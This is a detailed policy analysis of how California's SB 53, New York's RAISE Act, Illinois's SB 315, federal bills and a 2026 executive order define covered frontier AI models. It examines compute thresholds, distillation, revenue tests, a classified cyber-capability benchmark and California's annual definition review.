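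The foundation model definition may also exempt Airbnb, even if the original training counts. To be covered, its customer-service model would have to be "designed for generality of output", and Airbnb would have designed it to answer questions about bookings. Alibaba designed the underlying model to be general, so the exemption depends on whether the fine-tuned copy is a new model with its own purpose. If it is, the same argument could exempt a general model that someone fine-tunes specifically to attack computer networks.

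Most guides to the law do not address whose operations count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes the total as cumulative, including fine-tuning and modifications, but doesn't mention work split between companies. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page restates the statute.

Curl suggests counting all the computing used to build a model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. SB 1047 was more precise because its fine-tuning route applied only to a company that had itself used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Either approach would probably require the legislature to amend SB 53, since the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions but not adopt them. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi,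 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still listed which companies the policy should cover among the design choices California faces as it begins to implement the law.

### From July to September 2025

SB 53 began as a narrower bill about a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections. On 9 July 2025, after the governor's expert group had reported, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments that would require the largest AI companies to disclose their safety practices (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Assembly committee's two analyses show how the scope then changed.

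| Text (2025) | Developers with duties | Models those duties concerned | Who could change the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | All of the developer's foundation models, with some exceptions | The Attorney General, by regulation |
| 16 July, committee amendments | Same, with revenue above $100 million | Same | Same |
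| 5 September | Anyone who met the compute test, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Only foundation models above 10^26 operations | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

The most important change for the law's assumptions about technology was in which models it covered. In July, the bill used the operations count to identify developers. Once a company had trained one very large model, its duties extended to all its foundation models, although its safety protocol could exclude those that posed no material catastrophic risk. By September, each model had to meet the count on its own to be covered.

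Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then a stronger successor with 8 × 10^25, because it has shifted its effort to post-training. OpenAI probably made a similar shift, at a smaller scale, between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The July text would have covered both models, but the enacted law covers only the first, weaker one. The July text would also have covered small models that the company distilled from its large one. It relied only on the assumption that a company able to build dangerous models would have done at least one enormous training run, which is considerably safer than assuming that every dangerous model comes from such a run.

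The revenue condition came from the July hearing. The committee's *SB 53* (2025) analysis quoted the California Report's conclusion that training compute may work best as an initial filter, and offered the revenue threshold as a response. The threshold was at best a partial response, because one of the report's concerns was that a compute count can miss important models, and requiring developers to meet a second condition can only remove some from coverage. The same round of amendments deleted a proposed finding that 10^26 operations "captures the current frontier" of foundation model development, so the enacted law doesn't explain the number.

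Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued in September that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful and potentially risky model. But removing the revenue threshold would not have made the law cover DeepSeek's R1, because the compute used to train it was also far below the law's threshold.

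The September amendments also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. According to the July analysis, the new definition could have used a model's capabilities instead of raw compute. The Attorney General could not have brought in less well-resourced developers, or those well behind the frontier, without new legislation. The provision would still have followed the California Report's advice to keep the metric itself replaceable.

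Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and makes recommendations, which only the legislature can act on. The law firm Orrick, in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes the review as a safeguard against scope creep, because cheaper computing may push more models past the threshold. The committee had stressed the opposite concern, that more efficient training would let a model that poses catastrophic risk stay below the threshold. "Foundation model" is not on the review list, so the department has no explicit instruction to reconsider that definition's references to a broad data set or the designer's purpose.

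### Duties that assume weights, languages and releases

Some of SB 53's duties rest on assumptions that do not appear in its definitions. The mildest is in the report that every frontier developer must publish when it releases a frontier model. The report must list the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces. Asking for languages makes sense for a chatbot, but there may be no useful answer for a system that controls machinery or operates inside computer networks. The developer could say so and still comply.

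The provisions on model weights assume more. SB 53 defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. This definition is broader than the one in Commerce's 2024 draft, which referred to the layers of a neural network. Large frontier developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. One of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" is unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury.

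These rules work well if a model's abilities are stored mainly in its weights, but less well if much of the ability depends on a separate memory, a search procedure or a collection of specialised tools. Stealing those without the weights would not trigger the incident category for weights, even if someone died as a result. The theft might still lead to an incident reportable under another category, such as harm from a catastrophic risk or loss of control that causes injury.

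The schedule for public reports assumes that models are released as distinct products. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, by making it available to a third party. If a company updated a model's weights every night, each update might be too small to count as substantial, yet the model could be very different after six months. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, so they have no published criterion to follow.

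*More on SB 53* warns that the phrase "substantially modified" might require the original developer to publish a new report whenever an unaffiliated company modified its model, even if the developer didn't know about the change. The trade groups also asked for an express exemption. The law's text gives this worry limited support, since the duty arises "before, or concurrently with, deploying" the modified version, and the original developer does not deploy another company's version. An explicit exemption would still have been clearer.

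Two other duties recur on a schedule and would work for a system that changes continuously. Large frontier developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The second duty applies even to models they never release.

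California's proposals for its next rules depend less on release dates. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a November announcement of recommendations from a state report, calls for independent safety testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". That would suit a continuously updated system better than a report at each launch, but officials would still need a definition that covers the system.

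## June 2025 to 2026: New York drops its own definition for California's, and others follow

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The act covered any kind of AI model above certain thresholds and, unlike SB 53, dealt directly with knowledge distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to replace most of it, and the replacement uses California's definitions. Illinois has since enacted nearly the same wording, and members of Congress have put much of it into a federal bill.

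### The definition New York passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) gave two ways for a model to count as a "frontier model":

- its training took more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million; or
- a developer produced it by applying knowledge distillation to a model that met the first test, at a compute cost above $5 million.

The first route was close to SB 1047's main test. The route applied to any "artificial intelligence model", which included any system that used "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs. A model did not need broad training data or a wide range of uses to qualify.

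The act was a little more precise than SB 1047 about cost. It used average published prices for cloud computing in the United States and counted only the "final training run", which presumably excludes experiments before the run that produced the model. But if a developer pretrains a model and later applies reinforcement learning, someone could argue that only the last stage is "final", and most of the cost might then not count.

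New York's distillation clause named a training method, as the executive order's definition did, but it broadened the definition rather than narrowing it. The order made self-supervision one of several conditions, so a model that lacked it could fall outside the definition. New York made distillation an alternative way to qualify. If developers had stopped distilling models, the clause would have had no models to cover, and the main test would have worked as before.

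### A larger model teaching a smaller one

The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output "to train a smaller artificial intelligence model with similar or equivalent capabilities". This describes the usual kind of distillation well, but several of its words could exclude other kinds.

"Larger" and "smaller" presumably refer to parameters, though the act does not say whether to count all of them or only the active ones. Suppose a teacher has 300 billion parameters, all active, and its student is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion in total and 20 billion active. The student is larger than the teacher by total parameters but much smaller by active parameters. A student the same size as its teacher would not qualify, even if it had been trained entirely on the teacher's outputs.

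"Supervised" normally means learning from examples that come with answers. If the teacher only scored the student's attempts, and the student improved by reinforcement learning, the developer could argue that it had not used a supervised technique. It could try the same argument if it pretrained the student on text the teacher had written, since predicting the next token is usually called self-supervision. A court might well reject the argument in both cases, because the student still learns from the teacher's output.

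The definition refers to similar capabilities, but the act includes no test for similarity. For example, it is unclear whether a student model is similar enough if it matches its teacher at attacking computer networks but is much worse at everything else.

The distillation route also required the teacher model to meet the main test, so a model distilled from a distilled model would not have been covered unless the original teacher had also been used to train it.

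### What $5 million would have caught

The practical reach of the distillation route depended on prices. For illustration, take the figures used earlier for SB 1047, a chip-hour at $2 and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second from each chip. Both are assumptions. The number of operations that $5 million buys is then:

($5 million ÷ $2) × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 3.6 × 10^24

This is slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Distilled models that used between that amount and 10^26 operations, about a 28-fold range, would have been frontier models only by this route. The table applies the distillation test to four hypothetical models distilled from one that met the main test.

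| How the developer trains the student | Operations | Cost | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes 32 billion parameters on 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each | 1.9 × 10^18 | About $3 | No |
| Trains 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | $1 million | No |
| Trains 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | $8.8 million | Yes |
| Trains 300 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^25 | $125 million | Yes |

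The clause would therefore have covered distillation on the scale of pretraining but not cheap fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers. The result for the first student could change if the "final training run" included the original training of the 32-billion-parameter model, but the act does not specify whether it does.

The computation used to generate the teacher's answers probably did not count towards the $5 million either, if the answers were generated before the student's training began. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations per active parameter as training on it, so if the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student, generating the answers takes more computation than training the student on them.

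The act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists $5 million of distillation among the criteria for being a large developer, but the statute's definition is narrower. A company that only distilled other companies' models, at $8.8 million each, would have had to produce a dozen distilled models before the act applied to it.

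So the route mostly covered the smaller models of companies that had also trained a very large one. That is still useful, because SB 53 does not cover those smaller models.

The act also required large developers to describe how they would test whether a model could become more dangerous at inference, if "executed with increased computational resources" or combined with other software. Neither possibility affected which models the law covered, but the requirement shows that the drafters did not treat a model's abilities as fixed when training ended.

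### The exchange for California's wording

New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amend it in the next session, through a chapter amendment. In December 2025, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the whole act with SB 53's language, which observers generally regarded as the lighter approach. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) described the same proposal on 11 December. Legislators at first resisted what they saw as a serious weakening, according to City & State New York (2025), and their leaders won some changes before Hochul signed the original text on 19 December.

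The legislature finished passing the amendment on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment postponed the law's effective date to 1 January 2027. The original law was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after signing, so on a literal reading New York's own definition may have been in force for eight days.

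The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the old article. The new article defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it uses California's definition of a foundation model word for word. It drops the $100 million cost condition and the distillation route. As in California, developers with revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

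Neither version covers everything that the other does:

| Hypothetical model | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Learns only by attacking simulated networks; 2 × 10^26 operations costing $278 million | Covered | Probably not covered |
| General model distilled from a frontier model; 10^25 operations costing $14 million | Covered, if its developer is large | Not covered |
| General model; 1.2 × 10^26 operations costing $83 million after chip prices halve | Not covered | Covered |
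| General model, not distilled; 8 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered |

Removing the cost condition improved the definition, since falling computing prices can no longer reduce the number of models it covers. The amended text also expressly counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which suits the way developers now work. But New York could have removed the cost condition and kept the rest of its definition. Instead, it replaced a main test that specified almost nothing about training method with one that requires broad data, and it dropped its only provision on distillation.

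The reasons people gave for the change had little to do with how either law defined the models it covers. In announcing the agreement, Hochul mentioned published safety frameworks with standard criteria, 72-hour incident reports and a new state office, but not which models the law would cover. The industry group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), welcomed alignment with California because it reduced "patchwork policy" for companies that operate in several states. Federal pressure may also have mattered. On 11 December, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws, complaining of 50 "discordant" state regimes. A law that matches California's is harder to describe that way.

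MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that several provisions of the original RAISE Act survived. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds a few important differences from SB 53. One of these differences affects which developers are covered. New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could treat two companies that agreed to split a training run as one developer. SB 53's wording does not provide for this.

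New York also gave its new office the power to make rules implementing the law. The office could perhaps use that power to explain what a "broad data set" is, but it could not remove the requirement.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law and the first to require independent safety audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though large developers have until 2028 to publish their frameworks and begin the audits.

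Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring California's and New York's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the three conditions for a foundation model, the 10^26 threshold and the rule for counting operations. It includes groups acting in concert, as New York's law does. Like SB 53, it encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents with foundation models that are not frontier models.

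Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly differently from California and New York. In those two states, the definition depends on whether the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. That wording is the best textual argument that a company fine-tuning someone else's model need not count the original training. The Illinois definition depends on whether a person trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. That could still mean the person's own computing, but it makes it easier to argue that the total for the finished model counts. Airbnb, Curl's example of a company that fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen, might therefore be a frontier developer in Illinois but not in California.

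Illinois lawmakers had also drafted other definitions, including one in a General Assembly bill that required a foundation model to use "self-supervision in the training process", as well as broad data and a wide range of uses. The bill left out the executive order's "generally", which had made it unclear how much self-supervision a model needed. Any amount would apparently be enough under the bill, but a model trained without self-supervision would not qualify.

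A different Illinois General Assembly bill covered any AI model that either exceeded 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. SB 315 uses neither alternative. At $2 per chip-hour, the other bill's dollar test would cover models from 7.2 × 10^25 operations upwards. At $1, the dollar test would add nothing, but every model above 10^26 would still be covered, whereas falling prices could leave some of those models uncovered under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. The bill's definition also had no broad-data requirement, and it probably depends less than any other state wording on how developers train a model.

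### The federal drafts

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft's frontier provisions closely follow the state laws, including the definition of a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

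In the states, revenue affects only how many duties a frontier developer has, but the draft required revenue above $50 million to be a frontier developer at all. That requirement rests on a business assumption, that whoever builds a dangerous model will already be selling something. A research company that had raised billions, trained a model with 10^27 operations and sold nothing would have had no duties as a frontier developer.

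The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says laws on the use or deployment of AI would have stayed in force. A Democratic commission in the House criticised the draft as inadequate to the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

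The sponsors then moved the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

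The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) keeps the definition of a foundation model but changes the money tests again:

| Text | To be covered at all | To reach a higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Original RAISE Act | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | No higher tier |
| California, amended New York, Illinois | No money test | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
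| Federal draft, June 2026 | Revenue above $50 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No money test | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development; a top tier starts at $5 billion and $10 billion |

Counting development spending makes sense because the total does not depend on how a company trains its models. At the rates Denain and Wu found, MiniMax and Z.ai would spend roughly $420 million and $650 million on research computing in three years. They would reach the $1 billion tier only if salaries and other costs made up the difference. But the spending test does not replace the other conditions. A company that spent $20 billion would still not be a frontier developer if it trained its system without broad data, and it would not be a large frontier developer if it had not yet sold anything.

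Two smaller changes make the federal text less adaptable than the state laws it copies. The states count computing for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", which is broad enough to cover training methods not yet invented. The FRONTIER Act instead refers to any "other substantial modification", and elsewhere defines that term as a significant change in how a model "is deployed", such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Together, the two clauses may exclude a new kind of further training that is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they had already used "material modification" for changes to a company's safety framework and needed another term.

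The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds for computing, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them, which looks deliberate. The official would have to choose the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms as well as better hardware. Yet the official could only raise the thresholds to cover fewer models as chips get cheaper, not lower them to cover more models as training becomes more efficient.

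### One wording in several places

A common definition lets a developer count its operations once and know where it stands in all three states, and a court decision or official guidance in one state will help in the others. It also gives companies less reason to move work between states to avoid a stricter rule. Pritzker presented the Illinois law as a response to federal inaction, and Capitol News Illinois describes it as part of a state-led push for a national framework.

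But the other states also copied the gaps in California's definition. A system trained on narrow data with 10^27 operations would probably fall outside all three laws and the FRONTIER Act, and so would a strong general model distilled with 10^25. The original RAISE Act would have covered both if their developers were large enough and the models had a connection to New York. It applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in the state. Because most leading models are available there, New York's broader definition could have covered models that other states' laws missed.

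The gap for narrow data has little effect today, since the largest publicly documented training runs are for general models trained on broad data. The distillation gap already matters because developers sell smaller models distilled from large ones.

Most of the benefit of uniformity comes from imposing the same duties, which does not require covering the same models. If New York had adopted California's forms, deadlines and safety frameworks but kept distillation as a route to coverage, a developer would have had to publish the same kind of report for a few more models. That would have added some work, but much less than following two different sets of rules.

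The shared wording may also be harder to correct. The first state to broaden its definition will bring back a little of the patchwork that New York's amendment was meant to avoid, and companies will probably object to that. If each legislature waits for the others, a flaw in the definition may last until Congress acts.

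## 2026: capability tests in Washington and a yearly review in California

While other states were copying California's definition, the White House adopted a very different one. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it performs well enough at cyber operations on a classified government test. The order sets no condition on training data and no minimum number of parameters or operations. California kept its threshold of 10^26 operations but directed a state department to reconsider it every year, using criteria that the federal test would mostly not meet.

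### A threshold for hacking ability

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the level at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing.

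The order gives the decision to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who must consult several other officials, but it is slightly ambiguous about which decision it means. The words "such a determination" follow a sentence about setting the threshold, so the Director may only set the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as also giving the Director the final decision about each model, which is probably right, since the order names nobody else to make it.

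"AI model" is also undefined, which matters more for a capability test than for an operations count. The same network may be much better at breaking into computers when it has a vulnerability scanner, a place to store notes and permission to run programs. These tools can change the result of a hacking test without changing the number of training operations, so the NSA has to decide whether it is testing a model or a whole system.

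The order also uses the term when it directs the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A capability definition suits both uses, because the ability to find software flaws helps attackers and defenders alike. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the category to dual-use technologies such as lasers and sensors, which have both civilian and military applications.

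### What is known of the framework

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that industry partners would meet the next day to discuss it. The official gave no details of the framework's contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would use it.

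Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies, and a coalition from the left and right called for the framework's release. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner (2026) reported the same on 13 October in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. Conner says it is also unclear which models the framework covers.

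Outside descriptions of the order can include requirements that its text does not. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. That description fits the models that prompted the order, but the order does not require a model to be general-purpose or among the most advanced, so a system that could only break into computer networks could qualify.

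Before the framework was final, the government had also acted on individual models without a definition. According to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Naming individual models avoids any assumption about how developers make dangerous systems, but developers can't predict which model the government will name next.

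### What a capability-only definition gains and loses

The order can cover a large pretrained language model, a small model distilled from a stronger one, and a system that learned entirely by attacking simulated networks, if all three reach the same level of hacking ability. SB 53 would probably not cover the last of these at any scale, and it would not cover the distilled model if its training took less than 10^26 operations. The federal definition depends less on current training methods than any other in force.

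The definition's main limitation is that it tests only for cyber capability. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but was mediocre at hacking, would not be a covered frontier model. The 2023 order's capability element also included weapons and the evasion of human control. Today's most capable general models tend to be strong at both coding and science, so a cyber test may pick out some models that are dangerous in other ways. It would do so only because developers train general models, so the definition would still partly depend on pretraining, even though it does not mention it. A specialised biology model could be far ahead in its own field and score zero on the test.

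The test could also be designed around language models. If it gives instructions in English, lets the model type commands, and scores how far the model gets into a network, a language model can start at once, but a system trained only on network traffic might not understand the instructions. That system would then fail unless somebody built a suitable interface. It is not publicly known whether the NSA's process has this problem, but any capability test has to present its tasks in a form that will suit some systems better than others.

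Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 10% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is:

1 − 0.9^n

If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% chance of breaking in on one attempt has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. If the threshold were a 50% chance of breaking in, the model would be covered when testers allowed seven attempts but not when they allowed one. Allowing many attempts is usually more realistic, because real attackers can often try again, but it costs more. The threshold therefore has to specify both a score and a budget for tools, time and inference.

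Every capability test has a timing problem, because a model cannot be tested before training begins. The order reduces this problem somewhat by letting developers ask about models still under development, so they could submit an unfinished version partway through training. But an early version can be a poor guide to the final model's abilities. If reinforcement learning late in training raised hacking ability as sharply as it raised DeepSeek's mathematics scores, a test of the base model would give false reassurance.

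The access period also depends on a model having a release date. The 30 days come before a developer plans to share a model with trusted partners, so a company that used a covered model only internally would have no date to count back from, even though the model would still be covered.

Finally, a fixed level of ability will not stay at the frontier. As abilities spread to cheaper models, a threshold that covers three models this year might cover dozens next year, many of them small. The NSA could raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, since the order directs agencies to "maintain" the process as well as develop it. The higher threshold would then exclude models as good at hacking as those covered a year earlier. Raising it is defensible if defenders have used the year to fix the flaws such models can find; otherwise, it reduces the government's workload without making the models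 any safer.

### Secrecy and the lack of an outside check

There are good reasons to keep parts of a cyber test secret. If the tasks were public, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident when collecting data from the internet, and the scores would mean much less. Some tasks might also reveal unpatched flaws or the NSA's techniques.

These reasons apply more strongly to the tasks than to the standard. The government could keep the test networks secret but publish the kinds of ability it looks for, the tools and number of attempts it allows, and roughly how well a model must do. Developers would then have some idea of whether their models would meet the standard. A precise public threshold might tempt them to aim just below it, as a compute threshold can, but this would be harder without seeing the tasks.

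A developer can currently learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government, as hightechir notes in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, so the definition's reach depends on who takes part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline or if the criteria are narrow. Participation can bring advantages because the government helps choose which partners get early access, and hightechir expects this to make the scheme less voluntary over time. But Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A method-neutral test should do better than an operations count at covering unfamiliar systems from small laboratories, but those laboratories may never come forward.

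The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly to the NSA both writing the standard and judging who meets it, because nobody outside the agency would catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

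The proposal would add time and cost, but it is a sensible way to reduce the risk of technical error, since cleared experts can check a classified test without publishing it. It would be less useful to developers who want to plan ahead, or to members of the public who want to know why one model is covered and another is not.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes moving the lead role in evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. The government already evaluates models through NIST, but the order gives NIST only a supporting role. Changing the lead agency would not by itself widen the test beyond cyber operations; that would require a statute or new wording in the order.

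### Congress moves towards testing

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that Congress was considering by early December: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

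A regulator would still need a way to choose which models to test. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used California's definition. If a bill joined that definition to a federal testing regime, the operations count would serve as the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. Capability would then determine how the law treated the large general models that met the definition, but dangerous systems outside it would go untested.

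### California's yearly review

Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of three terms as technology changes. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists 1 January 2027 as the first due date and gives no end date.

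The section, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's website, sets an aim for each term. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models "at the frontier" of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. The first two aims concern a model's or company's position relative to others, not the danger it poses. A definition that covered only the ten best models would meet the aim for "frontier model" even if the eleventh were also dangerous. SB 1047 had at least required the state, when resetting the bill's thresholds, to consider how much computing went into covered models likely to cause critical harm.

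In making its recommendations, the department must take account of:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations on catastrophic risk;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government;
- whether a developer can tell before training or deploying a model that it will be covered, and the earlier the better;
- how simple it is to decide whether a person or model is covered;
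- whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer.

The department must also align its recommendations with a definition adopted in a federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the state law's purposes.

Compute meets these criteria better than capability tests do, though by a wider margin on some than on others. The table compares both with a company's yearly spending on AI computing, a measure that does not depend on how the company trains its models.

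| Criterion | Training operations | Capability test | Company spending on AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training | Yes, for a planned run | No, only a forecast | Yes, from the previous year's accounts |
| Simple to apply | Mostly, apart from disputes over what and whose computing counts | No, because results vary with tools and attempts | Fairly, once the law says what counts as AI spending |
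| Verifiable by outsiders | Weakly at present | Well, if both the model and the test are public | Partly, through audited accounts |

Early notice is the strongest argument for a compute threshold. The section provides for earlier determinations only "if possible", but a pure capability test would do badly on this criterion.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute only roughly, and regulators mostly rely on companies' own figures. A published test is easier to check, because anyone with access to a released model can run it. For unreleased models, outsiders can verify neither compute nor test results without the developer's cooperation. The federal benchmark is harder to verify than either compute or a published test, because outsiders cannot see the test even when they can use the model.

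The duty to align with federal definitions has little force so far. The executive order leaves its threshold to a classified process, so the department has no threshold to copy, and neither the order nor its voluntary framework probably counts as a "federal law or regulation". If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its July definition, which borrows California's wording, the duty would give California a reason to keep that wording. The department might also consider the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, although it comes from a foreign law rather than a standards body.

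The criteria still allow a better definition than the present one. One option is to return to the approach in SB 53's July 2025 draft, which used the operations count only to identify developers and then covered nearly all their foundation models. A company planning its first very large run would know that its later models would be covered too. This rule is about as simple as the current one, and outsiders could apply it more easily because they would only have to establish once that a company had passed 10^26 operations. The department could recommend something similar by changing the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", both of which are on its list.

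### The term that is missing from the list

The department's yearly review covers the operations count, but the department has no express duty to reconsider the conditions on broad data and generality, because "foundation model" is not on the list.

The omission may reflect what lawmakers expected to change. In 2025 they could see that the threshold of 10^26 operations would soon be outdated, but they had little reason to think that the best systems might stop learning from broad data. Descriptions from the time give the review a broader scope than the section itself does. A California Legislature analysis describes it as guidance on "redefining the scope of this bill", and the Governor of California (2025) said at the signing that the department would recommend "appropriate updates to the law".

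Nothing in the section forbids the department from adding that a listed definition has stopped working because of an unlisted one. A court would normally infer from a list of three terms that the legislature meant to leave out the others. That inference matters a great deal when an agency claims power over somebody, but here the department would only be giving advice, which the legislature could ignore and which would not change anyone's duties.

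The department may also recommend changes to the definition of "frontier model", which begins "a foundation model that was trained". More directly, it could propose replacing "foundation model" there with "artificial intelligence model", which the law already defines very broadly. The frontier threshold would then apply to any sufficiently large training run, as SB 1047's did, without any change to the definition of a foundation model.

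A proposal to cover other systems would go beyond the legislature's aim, which is for the term to apply to "foundation models" at the frontier. The criteria on early notice, simplicity and verification also refer to foundation models. The better view is that the department can still recommend the change but would have to explain openly that it was departing from that aim. It is not obliged to look for this gap in the definition, and may well not do so before someone builds a powerful system that the definition misses.

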